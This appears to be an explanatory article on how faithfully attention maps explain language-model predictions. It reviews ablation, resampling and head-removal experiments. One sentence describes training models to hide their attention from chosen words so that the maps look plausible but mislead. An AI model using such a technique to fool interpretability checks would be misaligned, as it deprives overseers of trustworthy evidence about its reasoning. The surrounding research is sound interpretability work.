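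Information about the word can remain even when the cosine falls. Suppose the original vector has length 1 and later layers add a perpendicular vector of length 3. The cosine falls to 1/√10, or 0.32, but the original component is intact, and a head whose key matrix reads that direction can still use it. Similarly, in Brunner and colleagues' results, direct comparison with the input vectors worked less and less well after layer 4, while the trained map still recovered most words.

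However, keeping the word isn't enough to justify the label either. The vector at "a" may well still encode the word "a", but the Zambia features helped attract the head's attention. Abdelhalim and colleagues' conclusion about word labels is therefore stronger than their argument supports.

Attention maps still looked linguistically structured in experiments that shuffled token embeddings, added noise to the scores and swapped positions. This is a good reason not to judge a map by how plausible it looks. But it doesn't show that the original patterns were meaningless, because the attention weights in each case still determine how the head combines the vectors it receives.

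Many readings of attention don't depend on word identity. A previous-token head still attends one place back, whatever that position contains, and a sink still receives a large share of the attention. The weights are still the exact coefficients for the value vectors in that layer. Feature-based explanations can also use the mixing, as Anthropic did when it traced the Zambia features to an earlier head. Readings fail when they treat a row or column label as a description of the vector, as in the claim that a head links "Labradoodle" to "dog" because it represents categories.

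Some summaries of attention have the same problem. Brunner and colleagues object to adding up the attention a position receives across layers, because the position may hold a different mixture of information in each layer. The share of attention on a span can also mislead. In a causal model, information moves only forwards, so attention to a document may retrieve instructions that came before it, but attention to those instructions can't retrieve anything from the document.

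A word label is still reasonable if it passes a substitution test. In the Zambia text, one could replace "a" with "another" and, separately, replace "chikumbuso" with a name unrelated to Zambia. If only the second change reduces the attention from "Ivory", the column's label is wrong even though its weight is correct.

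## Do attention summaries predict what the model does?

A substitution test changes the words and checks whether the attention changes. Other tests change the attention, or remove whatever receives it, and check whether the output changes. Researchers began arguing over such tests in 2019, and many later warnings about attention maps go back to that dispute, although the models in it weren't transformers.

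### The dispute of 2019

The early tests mostly used text classifiers built from recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and produce a vector hₜ at each word that also reflects the surrounding words. A single attention layer gives each word a weight αₜ and adds up the weighted vectors. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a film review is positive, the prediction is

p = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ) = σ(Σₜ αₜ(θ · hₜ))

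where θ is a learned vector and σ turns any number into a probability. With no other heads or layers to consider, the weights had a better chance of explaining the output than they do in a transformer.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, expected attention weights that explain a prediction to agree with other measures of word importance. They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each word, and with the effect of deleting each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On IMDb film reviews, τ between weights and gradients averaged 0.37, which means the two rankings agreed on about 69% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, τ was only about 0.1. The comparison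 with word deletion gave similar results.

When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, τ rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. Much of the disagreement therefore arises because the recurrent network mixes information from different words before attention is applied.

In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, different weights should change it. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and separately searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. For many texts, the search found weights that barely overlapped with the original ones. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste" and gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Alternative weights that favoured "was" gave the same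 probability, and shuffling the weights typically changed it by only 0.006.

Such alternatives are easy to find because the prediction depends only on the weighted average of θ · hₜ. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so the search can vary 178 weights freely while keeping that average fixed. Suppose the recurrent network has encoded the reviewer's verdict at both "waste" and "was", so that θ · hₜ is −4.6 at each. Putting all the weight on either word would give the same prediction, σ(−4.6) = 0.01.

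The one exception was detecting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries. Shifting the model's attention to other words changed its prediction, probably because only a few words in a summary indicated the disease.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by their importance to the model's decision, regardless of what information those vectors contain from other words. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and recorded whether the classifier's decision changed. In models with two attention layers, one over words and then one over sentences, they tested only the sentence layer.

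In 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, removing the most-attended sentence did not change the model's decision, and neither did removing a random sentence. In another 8% to 12%, only removing the most-attended sentence changed it. Cases where only removing the random sentence changed it were rare, so the largest weight did carry some information.

Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time until the decision changed. They ordered the removals either by attention weight or by gradient, which measures how much the decision would respond to a small change in each weight. In every model that mixed information between words before attention, the gradient order took fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. In models without this mixing, the attention order generally did as well or better.

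Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights. The parts of a model that compute attention weights are trained together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

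Their experiments added some missing baselines. On two news datasets, forcing all the weights to be equal hardly changed the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. If a classifier doesn't need attention, changing its weights can't show much about whether attention explains its predictions. They also trained the same model from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights differed considerably between runs, so it is less surprising that a search can find different weights.

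In another test, they used the weights to guide a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. The table gives its F1 scores with four sets of weights. The last set came from an "adversary", a model they had trained to make nearly the same predictions as the original while using different attention weights.

| Task | Equal weights | Weights the simple model learned | Original model's weights | Adversary's weights |
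|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model more than the weights it learned itself, and the adversary's weights did much worse on three of the four tasks. Ordinary training therefore produces weights that pick out useful words. But the original model may not have relied on those words, because a second model can benefit from information that the first one barely used.

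The three papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that different attention maps can produce the same prediction, and Serrano and Smith showed that a classifier can often reach the same decision without the items it attends to most. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights still aren't arbitrary. Later work found that how much attention can change without changing the prediction depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports failed attempts to train similar adversaries to produce different weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

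An attention map can also be convincing but wrong. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) describes how to train models to keep their attention away from chosen words, and reports that people found the resulting maps more believable than those of an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) calls an explanation plausible if it makes sense to people and faithful if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

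### Do later sentences attend to the ones that matter?

A language model has too many heads and positions to test every attention weight for faithfulness, so researchers must first choose a summary. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) chose one for reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working on a problem. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 1,920 heads, and ten mathematics problems that it solves 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

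They identified what they call receiver heads in three steps:

1. For each head, average the attention weights between every pair of sentences, which gives a table with one row and one column per sentence.
2. Take the mean of each column over later sentences at least four sentences away. This measures how much distant later text attends to the sentence.
3. Compute the kurtosis of these column means, average it over the traces, and select the heads with the highest values.

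Kurtosis measures how much a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. If one sentence out of 100 has a column mean of 0.01 and the others have 0, the kurtosis is 98. If ten sentences have 0.01, it is 8.1. Multiplying all the column means by the same factor doesn't change the kurtosis, so a head that sends 90% of its attention to a sink in the prompt can have the same kurtosis as one that attends only to the reasoning.

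The selection of receiver heads is fairly stable. Heads' kurtosis values on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with their values on the other half, so some heads consistently concentrate on a few sentences. The top 16 heads also tended to focus on the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their column means. But randomly selected heads correlated at 0.45, so much of this agreement isn't specific to receiver heads.

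Some of it may come from position. The counting effect lowers the column means of late sentences, while their closeness to the text that follows raises them. Bogdan and colleagues described both effects and found no sign that they invalidate the results, but corrected for them only by leaving out nearby pairs.

To measure a sentence's effect, they let the model continue each trace 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they kept only the continuations that replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning. A sentence's influence on a later sentence is the difference between the two groups in how often the later sentence, or something close to it, appears. In one trace, for example, the model at first assumed that a five-digit hexadecimal number needs 20 binary digits. A sentence that instead proposed converting the number to decimal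 sharply raised the chance of reaching the right answer, 19.

Sentences that received more attention from the top 64 receiver heads tended to have more influence on distant later sentences, but the average rank correlation was only 0.22. The correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces.

The consistency supports using attention as a rough guide, especially since it requires no extra runs of the model. Estimates from 100 continuations are also noisy, which lowers any correlation with them. Even another intervention didn't agree with resampling very well. When Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to a sentence and measured the change in the model's later predictions, these effects had a correlation of 0.20 with the resampling results, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. (These figures compare pairs of sentences, so they aren't strictly comparable with the 0.22.)

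However, a correlation of 0.22 is a poor guide to which sentences matter in a particular trace. If both measures followed a normal distribution, attention would identify the more influential of two sentences about 57% of the time. Attention can also be misleading for whole categories of sentence. Receiver heads attended strongly to sentences in which the model checked its work, but resampling showed that those sentences had relatively little influence on the final answer. Planning sentences ranked high on both measures.

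Bogdan and colleagues selected heads only by the shape of their attention. A method like Attribution with Attention, which learns from interventions how much each head should count, might do better.

### Adding attention to function words

If attention to certain words helps a model, increasing it might help more. Dangal and Shakya tested this with articles, prepositions and punctuation. They added a constant δ of up to 2 to the attention score of every such token, in every head and layer. With δ = 2, the average weight on these tokens at a distance of five rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 (16%) in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 (24%) in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

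Predictions improved little or not at all. For GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B, they did not improve significantly at any distance. For LLaMA-3.2-3B, they got worse by up to 5 percentage points on the study's measure. For OPT-1.3B, they improved by up to 2.8 points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero.

The largest of these models has 3.2 billion parameters, and the LLaMA results come from only two random seeds per model. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the attention shift only at a distance of five tokens, but many of the null results are at distances of 40 to 90.

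The measured shift is surprisingly small as well. If function words already get a share F of a row, adding δ to their scores multiplies their weights by

e^δ / (1 + F(e^δ − 1))

With δ = 2 and F = 0.3, the weights should grow by a factor of 2.5. A factor of 1.16 would require function words to have 84% of the attention already. The formula ignores differences between heads, but the gap between 2.5 and 1.16 makes it hard to know how much the intervention changed attention elsewhere.

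Even a clear null result wouldn't show that attention to function words is useless, because training may already have set it near the right level. Reducing that attention would better test whether the model depends on it.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through what the model computes at their positions, not through how much attention they receive. As evidence, they report that adding commas at clause boundaries did less harm than adding random content words. With the target 80 tokens away, the commas lowered GPT-2's probability for the correct word by 0.007, and the random words lowered it by 0.029. But the random words also went into random places, so their placement may explain part of the difference.

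In another experiment, Dangal and Shakya hid an invented name among three distractors. When the name was 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B ranked it above all the distractors in 84% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Their figures show attention falling off more steeply with distance in the LLaMA model, so its worse retrieval is consistent with what the decline in attention predicts, although they describe the result as the opposite. Both models also did better at 80 tokens than at 10, despite much lower average attention to that distance, which is better evidence for their view. This comparison is still imperfect, because changing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts.

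### Attention to a false claim

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, compared attention in right and wrong answers. Their prompts have the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but models often answer no when X is false. For each false claim, the researchers added up the last prompt token's attention to both copies of X and averaged the total over all heads and layers.

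Claim length can distort such a comparison. Suppose each token of a claim gets 0.1% of the attention. A 10-token claim then gets 1% and a 20-token claim gets 2%. If a model also makes more mistakes on long claims, its wrong answers will show more attention to the claim even though the attention per token is the same. Nguyen and Salim therefore fitted a regression for each model:

share = a + b × (1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if right) + c × (number of tokens in the claim)

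The coefficient b estimates the difference between wrong and right answers for claims of equal length. The table shows four of the ten models.

| Model | Share, right answers | Share, wrong answers | Difference (points) | Difference at equal length (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 3.8% | 7.1% | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 3.5% | 5.7% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
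| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The difference remained significant in nine models, all except Llama 3.2 3B. Length accounted for about a third of the difference in Qwen 3.5 27B and almost none in Llama 3.1 8B. The length control assumes that each extra token adds the same amount of attention, and it doesn't adjust for other differences between the claims, such as how obviously false they are.

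To test whether the extra attention causes the mistakes, Nguyen and Salim reduced it by subtracting a constant from the scores between the answer's tokens and the claim. They chose the constant for each model on 50 questions and tested it on others. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on false claims rose from 59% to 71%. When they asked the same model whether the claims were true, its accuracy on false claims fell only from 83% to 80%, so it had not simply become more inclined to answer yes. None of the other nine models clearly improved, although eight of them had shown the same association between attention and errors.

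A likely reason is that the extra attention is partly a result of fact-checking. An instruction not to check facts raised average accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81% for phrases such as "I believe" and "I think". Even with the intervention, the answer can also get information about the claim from the tokens after it, which have already attended to it. And as Nguyen and Salim define the intervention, it affects only the tokens the model generates, not the last prompt token, where they measured the attention.

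### Unnatural inputs

An intervention can also give misleading results. Setting a head's output to zero, or hiding a sentence from all later text, may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and the damage would then partly reflect that unusual state. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking attention has this problem. After removing some attention weights, Serrano and Smith rescaled the rest to avoid giving the classifier unusually short vectors. Kadem and Zheng describe another partial remedy, replacing a head's output with its average over a dataset.

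Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, used replacements from natural text. To decide which heads in a model could switch to a cheaper form of attention, they paired each retrieval prompt with a copy that had a different answer of the same type and length. They then ran the original prompt with one head's output taken from the copy. If m is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the other answer, the head's importance is

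(m_original − m_swapped) / (m_original − m_copy)

Suppose m is 6 on the original prompt, −4 on the copy and 5 after the swap. The head's importance is then 1/10. The swapped-in output is realistic, but it comes from a different prompt than the rest of the model's activations.

### Backup heads

A model can also compensate for what an intervention removes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Alice and Bob went to the shop, Alice gave a book to". Three heads, called name movers, attend to "Bob" and raise its logit. Removing all three reduced the model's preference for "Bob" over "Alice" by only 5%, because other heads changed their output. Several backup heads made up much of the loss, and heads that normally lower the correct name's logit, including the copy-suppression head 10.7 described earlier, lowered it less or even began to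 raise it. The change in head 10.7 fits its usual role of suppressing names the model is already predicting, since it has less to suppress once the name movers are gone.

Removing the name movers and the backup heads one group at a time can make both groups look unimportant. In an invented example, the preference for "Bob" is 3.0 in the intact model, 2.8 without the name movers, 2.9 without the backups and 0.5 without either. Removing one group lowers the preference by only 0.2 or 0.1, but removing both lowers it by 2.5. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) confirmed the backup effect by removing groups of heads in many combinations, using 256 pairs of names in one sentence template. The backup heads looked relatively unimportant while the name movers were working.

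In this case, attention can reveal backup heads that a single removal misses. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that backup head 10.6 gives "Bob" 29% of its attention in the intact model but contributes only 0.07 to the preference for it. After the name movers are removed, its contribution rises to 0.21. Ranking heads by how much they attended to the right name put known backup heads above comparison heads in 96% of pairs. The attention weights were a good guide to what these heads could do if other heads failed, even though they poorly reflected what the heads contributed in the intact model.

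When Tan and colleagues removed a head, they held the outputs of later attention layers at their original values so that those layers could not compensate. This measures the head's normal direct contribution, whereas ordinary removal measures what the whole model loses after it adjusts. The two measurements can differ greatly, so an attention summary may agree with one and not the other.

Compensation may also explain why Bogdan and colleagues had to remove so many receiver heads to see a clear effect. They suggest that long reasoning gives the model many chances to correct errors. They tested the model on 32 problems, using heads from the same layers as controls. Removing 128 heads made no significant difference to its accuracy of 64%. With 256 removed, accuracy was 49% for receiver heads and 53% for controls, and with 512 it was 28% and 37%. The gap at 512 heads is statistically significant,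 so receiver heads do seem to matter more than other heads in the same layers. But the experiment removed the heads' entire output, so it doesn't show that the effect came from losing their attention to particular sentences.
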